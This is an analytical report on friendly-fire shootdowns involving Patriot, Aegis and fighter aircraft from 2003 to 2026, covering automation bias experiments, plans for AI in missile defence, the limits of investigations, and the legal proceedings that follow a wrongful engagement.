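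The sky was exceptionally busy during the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1. An error rate of 0.1% per sortie would have produced 41 false alarms and about nine genuine alarms. American Patriot units did far better, shooting down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But there were only 11 engagements in total, so 18% were mistakes. Keeping mistakes below 5% of engagements in those conditions would have required an error rate of no more than about one in 87,000 sorties.

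The task force judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements with enemy missiles and probably in the ninth. Those missiles caused no coalition deaths or damage. The task force still concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews fought, and recommended giving operators more control.

It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These reduce the number of friendly tracks that a battery might mistake for missiles, and in this calculation halving that number helps as much as halving the error rate. Planners can also set up corridors without waiting for new software.

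### Saturation

The argument for automatic mode is that when many missiles arrive together, the crew may not have time to decide on each one. If 20 arrive within 60 seconds and each decision takes 10 seconds, the crew can decide on only six. In semi-automatic mode, the battery will not fire at the other 14, even if all six decisions are correct. In automatic mode, it can fire at all 20 if it has enough interceptors.

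Ten seconds is the low end of Bertuccelli's estimate for identification. At 60 seconds per missile, the crew would decide on only one of the 20. Even two crews, each taking 10 seconds per missile, would leave eight undecided. For one crew to get through all 20, it would have to decide every three seconds. The young French aircrew in the virtual-reality experiment took more than twice as long and did no better than chance. A person deciding every three seconds is unlikely to be assessing each missile before pressing the button.

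If the same 20 missiles arrived over 200 seconds, the crew would have time to consider each one. The rate of arrival matters, not the total, so a commander can sensibly require approval during a slow exchange and drop the requirement when a large salvo appears. Hawley warns that operators can also trust the machine too little, supervising it so closely that it cannot respond as fast as the attack requires.

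The hardest case for a commander is a missile salvo that arrives when many aircraft are in the air. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks. Automatic mode would fire at the 14 missiles that a crew had no time for, but with 1,000 friendly tracks and the error rate used earlier, it would also fire at about one friendly aircraft. A commander might reasonably accept that loss when choosing the mode, but a crew member with 20 tracks on the screen and 60 seconds left has little chance of preventing it.

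Another option is to use automatic mode only for ballistic missiles and require operator approval for everything else. This fits Hawley's advice, since his early work on Patriot found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The weakness of this option is that it relies on the software to identify ballistic missiles, and in 2003 the software misidentified an F-18 as one.

### Patriot and Aegis

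The US Navy has used a similar system, Aegis, differently. Aegis combines radars, computers and missiles on warships. Like Patriot, it can identify a track, recommend an attack or fire by itself while a person watches. The study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two systems to show how an organisation can make its operators trust a machine too much or too little.

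Aegis divides its automation into smaller sets of rules, called doctrines, which sailors can activate separately. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities to tracks, and a third removes false tracks, such as those from weather. For attacks, Auto SM flags threatening targets and leaves the firing to the crew, while Auto-Special fires at anything that meets set conditions unless someone stops it. These two doctrines closely match Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, so the main difference between the systems is not in what the machines can do.

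Aegis and Patriot crews differ mainly in staffing and habits. Aboard an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might not be working properly and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues therefore describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

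The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser then fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew might have held its fire if it had trusted the machine more, although more trust would not have helped with the false missile track of 2003.

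This comparison is too limited to establish which service has the safer method. It rests on a handful of disasters and on manuals from 1991 and 2002, and it appeared a month before another Aegis cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. A warship also has room for a larger team than a Patriot van does, and the two systems often face different traffic. The Navy's manual was not always cautious either, since it required sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and there was no correct IFF reply.

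The Army has moved some way towards the Navy's arrangement. In 2006 it tested a fire coordination centre for Patriot battalions, modelled on the command rooms of Aegis cruisers. If it worked, the centre would take firing decisions away from what one participant called "two people inside a van". More people with better information should catch more false alarms, but the Army still had to show that they could do so quickly enough. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that cause them remained far too common in the test.

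### Experiments with faulty identification aids

Human approval protects friendly aircraft only if people notice when the machine has misidentified one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), co-written by the former Pentagon official who presented Directive 3000.09, reports the largest experiment on this. Its data date from 2022, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer.

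They changed it 23% of the time. People with almost no knowledge or experience of AI switched in response to an AI's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more and 16% for those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

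In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

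This is encouraging, although the cadets were volunteers at the start of their careers, not air-defence operators. They were also better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct against 52% for the public, and had three more years to get used to AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not show that West Point's training caused it.

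The study also classed about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice and concluded that military training had not removed people's distrust of algorithms. That conclusion looks weak, because the number of trials is close to the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials in which people kept a first answer that was already right.

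Another result may be more relevant to a battery. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers treat this as well-judged trust, but they had randomised the advice. The "tested" adviser was therefore no more accurate than the other, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. A crew that relies on a false claim about testing is in the same position, and the people who made the claim deserve much of the blame for what follows.

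*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people did much worse. In the first, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's answers were random.

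When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72% before the robot's advice to 54% after it disagreed, which is little better than chance. Those who switched had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept theirs, and they remained about as unsure afterwards, so they deferred to the robot without being convinced by it.

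The two studies measure slightly different things, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more plausible reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again and check it against the guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. A Patriot crew is somewhere in between. It can send an IFF query and look up a flight history, but if the radar has created a false track, much of the other information on the screen comes from the same faulty source. Independent information from another radar or a pilot might therefore help more than telling operators to be sceptical.

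Experts doing their own jobs may also resist bad advice better than volunteers do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when participants were specialists working on realistic tasks. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to check the advice carefully, so one should be cautious about applying Holbrook's 58% to soldiers. Soldiers can still show the bias, as Patriot crews did in 2003 while doing their own job with lives at stake.

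An unreliable aid is not always harmful. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a reliable aid improved people's accuracy on a difficult task, and an unreliable one left them about as accurate as they were with no aid. Neither made a difference on an easy task. An unreliable aid in a control station could still do harm if commanders, expecting it to help, cut the crew or the time for checking.

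These experiments mostly resemble semi-automatic mode, because the participant had to give a final answer. In automatic mode the dangerous mistake is to do nothing, and the West Point researchers acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors. They cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If so, a Patriot crew that has seen hundreds of correct labels may be less likely to stop a wrong one than the experiments suggest.

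### AI in current systems

Most public evidence of AI in missile defence concerns plans. Officials at an August 2025 missile-defence symposium gave no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice, according to Defense One (2025), although some parts of missile defence, such as warning of targets, already have AI elements. A wrong warning can mislead a crew, but it does not launch an interceptor. Choosing targets and interceptors is much closer to the decision to fire, and no official has said publicly that machine learning makes that choice in Patriot or Aegis.

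The US Army is connecting its radars and launchers through the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which lets a control centre use data from many sensors instead of one battery's radar. This could relieve the isolation that the Defense Science Board described. In March 2025 the Army planned to define what human operators do at every IBCS terminal and launching station before adding AI and autonomy, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, wanted advanced AI and remotely operated systems ready for use beyond 2027.

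Starting with the operators makes sense. Hawley found that Patriot's designers had paid little attention to which jobs automation left to the crew or whether people could do them. But a list of current tasks will not be enough, because a task that an operator does well 50 times a day may become difficult if software handles 49 of those cases and leaves only the strangest one.

IBCS is also meant to support Golden Dome, the American programme for a national missile shield. Its plans include Patriot and a land-based version of Aegis, and its first priority is to connect the command and control of existing systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options*. Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, said AI would be needed to combine sensor data, choose a weapon for each threat and assess the damage. He wants operators to choose the amount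 of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a battle speeds up, Defense Daily reported.

Adjustable automation would improve on Patriot's all-or-none mode if there are useful settings between the two extremes. The saturation example supports Guetlein's expectation that operators will want more automation in a fast battle. The false-alarm example suggests that they should also check how many friendly aircraft are in the air before increasing automation.

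Israel's best-known military AI systems are for attack. In Gaza, Israeli forces used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants, as the West Point study notes. Neither is an interceptor system, so their use does not show how much machine learning there is in Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, or what its operators can override.

American officials say humans will keep a role in Golden Dome, but accounts of that role differ. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) quotes one official as saying that AI would "rapidly present options to decision-makers", which implies that a person chooses. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which implies that a person can veto the system's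 choice. Guetlein's adjustable automation would allow both, so operators cannot tell from a promise of human oversight whether the system will wait for their decision.

The official quoted by Breaking Defense also expected autonomy to reduce the number of people needed. That would save money, but the Navy relies on having several sailors check the same track. A smaller crew would also have less time to question what the AI proposes. Before cutting any posts, the Army could test the effect of smaller crews by giving crews of different sizes the same mix of missiles, friendly aircraft and false tracks, and counting how many of each they get wrong.

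## Friendly-fire investigations and what they found

Investigations of real shootdowns can show how a label came to be wrong and what else the crew could have known, while trials with planted errors can measure how often crews accept a wrong label. The public record of these investigations is uneven. Britain published a six-page summary of its inquiry into a Tornado lost in 2003, and the US Navy released a heavily redacted report on a jet that one of its cruisers shot down in 2024. The Army's reports on the 2003 losses were classified. Official statements and anonymous briefings describe the 2026 losses, but no findings have been published.

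### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. Both crew members died instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry.

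The Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When its radar picked up the Tornado, the screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired because the track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence.

The computer sorted objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a jet starting its descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have missed a type that nobody expected Iraq to have, but that risk was probably worth taking because so many friendly jets were flying home past the batteries.

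IFF should have prevented the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, although ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before the engines started and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no problem. Investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission.

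The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely cause of the IFF failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the fault. If the power failure disabled both IFF modes, the Mode 1 codes would not have saved the aircraft, although the inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor.

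The battery had few other ways to find out what was coming. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Better information about the air traffic existed elsewhere, and the inquiry considered it likely that a wider view would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

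Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer was likely to relabel the track as the Tornado's path changed. The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide, but in 2007 Hawley put it at less than 10 seconds. One minute seems the better estimate, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder and Hawley gives the figure only in passing, unless the two were timing different parts of the engagement. With a minute, the crew could at least have called the neighbouring battery, but with 10 seconds they could have done little except trust the label. Even with a minute, a crew that believed a missile was heading for them had a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early.

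The British inquiry blamed the rules of engagement, the crew's training, misleading instructions to aircrew, and return procedures that took no account of where the Patriots were, as well as the computer's criteria, the IFF problems and the battery's isolation. The RAF's commander-in-chief added two remedies: an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

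US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the Tornado's failed transponder, which its officials said had led Patriot to misidentify the jet, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its board found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The two countries had shared their evidence and agreed on the main facts, but someone who read only the American announcement could easily conclude that a British fault was the only cause. The British summary does not mention any punishment for the Patriot crew.

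### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders adopted a standby setting that kept batteries in automatic mode from firing. This made the next mistake possible because the protection lasted only until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Later in the war, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. To prepare for a possible shot, the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or, under pressure, forgot what that meant. The first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

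In semi-automatic mode, the order would have done what the director intended, because someone would still have had to authorise the launch. In automatic mode, it amounted to permission to fire. A log of orders and launches would show a shot immediately after a human command, as if the director had decided to attack, although the director had not.

The Army board that recommended a reprimand concluded that the director had enough evidence at the time to abort the interceptor. A general was to issue the reprimand, but Hawley mentions only the recommendation, and it is unclear whether the Army acted on it.

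Hawley calls the board's conclusion an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once it is known. Investigators who know that there was no missile can easily see the signs that the track was false. The director had to weigh those signs against the chance that the missile was real, moments after a launcher had fired unexpectedly. If the director had aborted the interceptor and the missile had been real, another board might have questioned that decision.

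This objection is reasonable but hard to check, because Hawley does not describe the evidence the board relied on. The criticism might be fair even without hindsight if a screen in front of the director plainly showed a friendly aircraft in the interceptor's path, but probably not if the evidence was scattered among several radars and radios. Hawley's other argument, that the crews acted as the Army had trained them to, does not depend on these details. Their commanders had also encouraged them to believe the system was reliable.

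Hawley has also given two accounts of what the radar tracked. In his 2007 report, Patriot misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. By 2017 he was describing a false track caused by interference, with the interceptor finding the F-18 only after launch. The later account is more detailed and explains more, but the two imply different remedies. A good IFF reply from the F-18 could have corrected a misclassification of the aircraft, but not a false track where there was no aircraft.

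### Two reviews of the Patriot losses

The two mistaken Patriot engagements of 2003 killed three aircrew. Several military bodies investigated, including the Army's inspector general and the Air Force. Two further reviews covered more than the individual shots.

The Defense Science Board task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong, but it said that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". The same failures had appeared in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix them. Their other main criticisms were of Patriot's largely automatic operation and the poor sharing of data between air-defence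 systems.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory began its review in 2004 at the request of Major General Vane, the air-defence centre's commander. Vane wanted the team to find out how the Army had got into a position where the two incidents were almost inevitable, rather than dissect the incidents again. The team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

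The team traced the losses to what it called "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated tasks without considering the effect on operators. The Army's test findings about wrong labels did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army drilled crews in routines and often put inexperienced people in key posts at both battery and battalion level. Designers and the Army had therefore been making it harder for crews to question a label for about 20 years before a crew in Kuwait had to do so. For this reason, Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much.

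According to Hawley, the Army board that investigated the losses judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". That judgement is hard to reconcile with singling out one officer for a reprimand.

Both reviews wanted operators to have more control, but the task force put broken equipment and missing links near the top of its list, while the laboratory concentrated on design decisions, training and military culture. Faulty IFF explains much of the Tornado case, but it explains little about the F-18 if the track was false, and it doesn't explain a director misjudging the effect of an order. The laboratory's explanation covers both losses better, but it is so broad that it could fit almost any accident with an automated weapon.

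Hawley's argument deserves to be taken seriously partly because he made it before the event, without the benefit of hindsight. In 1992, 11 years earlier, he wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automating air-defence command. Hawley recalls that after the war, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". That is Hawley's own account, and a general warning like his could not have predicted which battery would fail or when.

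Hawley also criticised his own profession. Army specialists had been reviewing how people worked with Patriot since the mid-1980s. Some of the problems behind the losses had begun to appear in earlier tests, but the specialists did not raise the alarm. The usual response was to call each problem a training issue that the Army could fix later, but the Army never fixed most of them.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

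On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was operating with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser commanded air and missile defence for the carrier's strike group, according to Baird Maritime's *Captain of US Navy ship involved in "friendly fire" shootdown relinquishes command*. It had been fighting off Houthi missiles and drones shortly before, and there seems to have been some confusion about whether that attack was over, according to a news report carried by Ubirata Online.

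The Truman's F/A-18 Super Hornets then began to return. The cruiser Gettysburg's screens showed them as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship fired an SM-2, a ship-launched anti-aircraft missile, and destroyed one of the jets. It fired another at a second jet, but that missile deactivated before impact. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

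The destroyed jet had been working as a tanker and was heading back after refuelling two fighters that were guarding the carrier group. AVweb's *Super Hornet Pilot Recounts Friendly Fire Incident* describes the pilot's account. The Navy has not verified it, but it appears to match the known events. According to the pilot, who watched the missile leave the Gettysburg and correct its course to intercept the jet, the pilot asked the other crew member whether he wanted to get out. They ejected moments before the missile hit, and both survived.

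The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had far more evidence available that its targets were friendly than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. According to The Washington Times, investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. It is unclear how many of the cease-fire calls came before the first missile launch. There were also technical faults in the data network, in the tracking reports that ships share and in identification.

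U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives three causes. The cruiser and the rest of the group had too few opportunities to train together, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup". Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser and the carrier had often been apart during the first three months of the deployment, which probably made these problems worse.

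Investigators found people at fault up and down the chain of command, according to Breaking Defense (2025). They had missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns, and had relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology. This is hard to reconcile with the usual contrast, in which the Army trusts its machines and the Navy trusts its people. It also shows a limit to the Army's plan to copy the Aegis command room, since extra people catch errors only if they speak up and someone with authority hears them.

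Investigators criticised the captain, Justin Hodges, most heavily. They concluded that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team in the command centre could not help him regain it. According to the report carried by Ubirata Online, they also judged his decisions to shoot wrong "when measured across the totality of information available" to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

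Judging the captain by the information "available" to him can introduce hindsight, because the word covers both what he had noticed and what was on a screen across the room or in a radio call that nobody passed on. If his team could not help him regain his awareness, some of that information probably never reached him in a usable form. The judgement is then partly about the ship as a whole, although it is worded as if it were only about him. It would still be fair to criticise him for how his command centre worked, since running it was part of his job.

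Accounts of Hodges's departure differ mainly because of the word "relieved". In the Navy, a new captain always "relieves" the old one, but Marine Corps Times's wording, that he "was relieved from his post" in January 2025, sounds like a dismissal. Hodges had taken command in February 2023 and handed over on 30 January 2025, near the end of a standard two-year tour. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) said he had finished his tour, though it noted that a handover ceremony at sea was uncommon.

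The best evidence on why Hodges left is the Navy's own release, which covers four incidents, including a collision between the Truman and a merchant ship. The Navy says it relieved the Truman's captain "due to a loss of confidence in his ability to command" but uses no such language about Hodges, so his departure looks routine. He may still have been reprimanded, because the Navy says it took "appropriate accountability actions" over the incidents but has declined to specify them.

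### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

In the next case, by contrast, no public account suggests that an automated weapon chose the targets. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the aircraft by mistake.

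Many people assumed this meant missiles fired from the ground. A day later, people familiar with the episode said investigators suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Three sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, could not confirm that account, but thought the survival of all six crew members pointed to small missiles fired from behind. The later reports are compatible with the statement, since a fighter on a defensive patrol is part of a country's air defences.

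The single-pilot account still depends on anonymous sources describing initial reports. Kuwait accepted responsibility for the losses, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses, citing Central Command, and does not identify who fired.

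If the story is right, the pilot had reasons to expect an attack. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait the day before. According to the Journal's source, the Kuwaitis were already nervous when their radar detected jets flying towards them.

Pilots also have standard ways to check an aircraft's identity. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence should first send an IFF query and, if there is no friendly reply, move in to identify the aircraft by sight. Even then, an unidentified aircraft that is just flying along has not shown hostile intent. The former pilot added that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, or whether a ground controller had told the Kuwaiti pilot that they were hostile. The controller's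 role matters a great deal for blame, because a pilot who trusts a controller's identification is in much the same position as a Patriot crew that trusts a computer's.

Requiring a person to fire each missile did not prevent these losses. The pilot could have noticed the mistake before any of the three launches, but someone who has decided that a formation is hostile is unlikely to reconsider before the second shot. A fighter pilot who approves a wingman's attacks on a group of targets could make the same mistake.

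What happened to the Kuwaiti pilot is unknown. Within about a month, one of the Americans was flying combat missions again, and a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran (CBS News, *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*, 2026).

The most recent loss was on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 crashed near Oman after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces around the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CBS News also treated this statement as confirmation of friendly fire in *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

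The full investigation continues. Central Command's statement does not identify the other aircraft or explain who or what picked the F-16 as a target, and it is unclear whether a weapon hit the jet. Until investigators answer these questions, the case is not evidence for or against automation.

### Warning signs

Most of the aircraft were flying towards the people who shot them down, or towards something those people were defending. The Tornado was descending to its base, the Super Hornets were returning to their carrier, and the F-15Es were approaching Kuwaiti radars. From the ground or a ship, a friendly aircraft coming home can look much like an attacking one. The F-18 shot down in 2003 is an exception if the radar track was false, because its flight path then did not affect the decision to fire.

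The shooters were expecting an attack, and those in the Red Sea and Kuwait had just been through one. People in that state are more likely to see the next contact as hostile. In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the identification data also had a fault, and another unit or person had the information that could have corrected it.

None of these signs is much use alone. Thousands of friendly aircraft flew home in 2003 while crews were expecting missiles, and crews would soon have ignored a warning that sounded each time. A combination is more informative. There is more reason to doubt that a track with no IFF reply is hostile if it is on a published return route and the battery has a poor link to its headquarters, as was the case with the Tornado.

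Some warning signs also appear long before the track does. Before the Tornado came into view, the battery's communications equipment was missing and its Mode 1 codes were not loaded. A commander who knew this could have tightened the battery's rules on self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, or warned pilots to keep clear, without having to decide within a minute. Commanders could likewise take precautions in advance when a cruiser has trained little with its carrier. Investigators who concentrate on the final seconds may miss this earlier period, when the mistake was easiest to prevent.

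### Why investigations cannot give an error rate

The Army described Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as 18%, or two out of 11 engagements. This figure is accurate for that war but a poor basis for predicting the rate in the next one. If the 11 engagements are treated as independent trials, two mistakes are statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The engagements were not independent, however, because the Army changed its procedures after the first mistake and the change contributed to the second.

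The rate also depends on what the shootdowns are compared with. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft during the war, so two shootdowns were extremely rare by that measure. A pilot flying home needs to know the risk per flight, while a crew looking at an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are false. The number of shootdowns alone is not enough to calculate either figure.

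A bigger problem is that investigators seldom see the mistakes that crews catch. Suppose one system labels 50 friendly aircraft as hostile and its crews stop 48 of the attacks. The crews have caught 96% of the errors, and there are two shootdowns to investigate. If another system mislabels only two aircraft and its crews catch neither, there are also two shootdowns. The two investigation reports might read much the same, even though the first force needs better software and the second needs better supervision.

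Near misses may be far more common than losses. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that a US official told CNN they "have been common in the Strait of Hormuz", because defending ships means getting close to drones and missiles in flight, where it is hard to tell one object from another. Patriot crews gave similar accounts after the 1991 Gulf War. The targeting of the third Super Hornet is on record only because the Gettysburg had already shot down another. If the crew had targeted all three jets without firing, the public would probably never have heard about it.

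Hindsight distorts the findings as well as the count. Investigators start with a loss and work backwards, so they are likely to list whatever they find as a cause. In 2003, trusting the system's label was a cause of two disasters, but crews had presumably also trusted it in the nine engagements with real missiles, where doing so looked like good discipline. To find out how much that trust contributed, investigators would have to examine the successful engagements just as closely and check whether crews had ignored contrary evidence there too.

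Investigators can partly correct for hindsight by showing the same recordings, mixed with recordings of real attacks, to experienced crews who do not know how the engagement ended. If most of them would also have fired, the original crew's decision was probably an ordinary one. If most would have held fire, criticism of the decision rests on more than an investigator's opinion after the event. The reviewing crews would still not feel the fear of a missile that might be real.

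Near-miss records would help supply the missing cases in which operators stopped a wrong shot, and the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to keep such records for autonomous weapons. The records depend on operators reporting near misses. An operator who stops a wrong shot at the last second may have approved it a few seconds earlier, and will be less willing to report this if a reprimand is likely.

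## Legal responsibility after a wrongful engagement

The American military separates the inquiry into a shootdown's causes from the proceedings that can punish someone or award compensation, so that people will be more willing to speak openly. A shootdown can lead to six proceedings in all, and each must establish something different.

| Proceeding | What it has to establish | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
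| Safety inquiry | Why it happened and how to prevent a repeat | Recommendations |
| Command investigation | What happened and who did what | Findings that can lead to discipline or trial |
| Discipline | That a person fell short of a duty | Reprimand, lost pay, removal from flying or command |
| Criminal trial | Every element of a particular crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Prison or dismissal from the service |
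| Claim against the state | Negligence and consent to be sued, or a breach of international law | Compensation |
| Claim against the manufacturer | That a defect or carelessness caused the harm | Compensation |

The order of investigations can change. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), a criminal investigation takes precedence once opened, and safety investigators who find evidence that a crime caused the event must stop work and report it.

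### What investigators can pass on

In a friendly-fire case, Air Force safety investigators may promise confidentiality to a reluctant witness, or to contractors who designed, built or maintained the equipment and are taking part in the inquiry. The Air Force then must not use the statement, or the investigators' analysis, to reprimand anyone, delay a promotion or decide who is liable for damages. A witness who lies loses this protection for the whole statement.

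Commanders who want to punish someone therefore need evidence from another source, usually an accident investigation board. These boards collect evidence for claims, litigation and discipline, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*. The Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004) explains that witnesses in such inquiries may testify under oath and have a lawyer. Safety investigators hand over all their unprotected factual material but not their conclusions, and their technical advisers may not advise the legal investigation.

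The accident board's conclusions are also of limited use in court. A federal statute, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, requires the board to give an opinion on the cause if the evidence is good enough, but bars courts from considering that opinion in any civil or criminal case. A prosecutor or plaintiff therefore has to prove the cause again. The statute does not mention reprimands, and the Air Force lists accident board reports among the sources that commanders may use for discipline, so the board's opinion can apparently still help to end a pilot's career.

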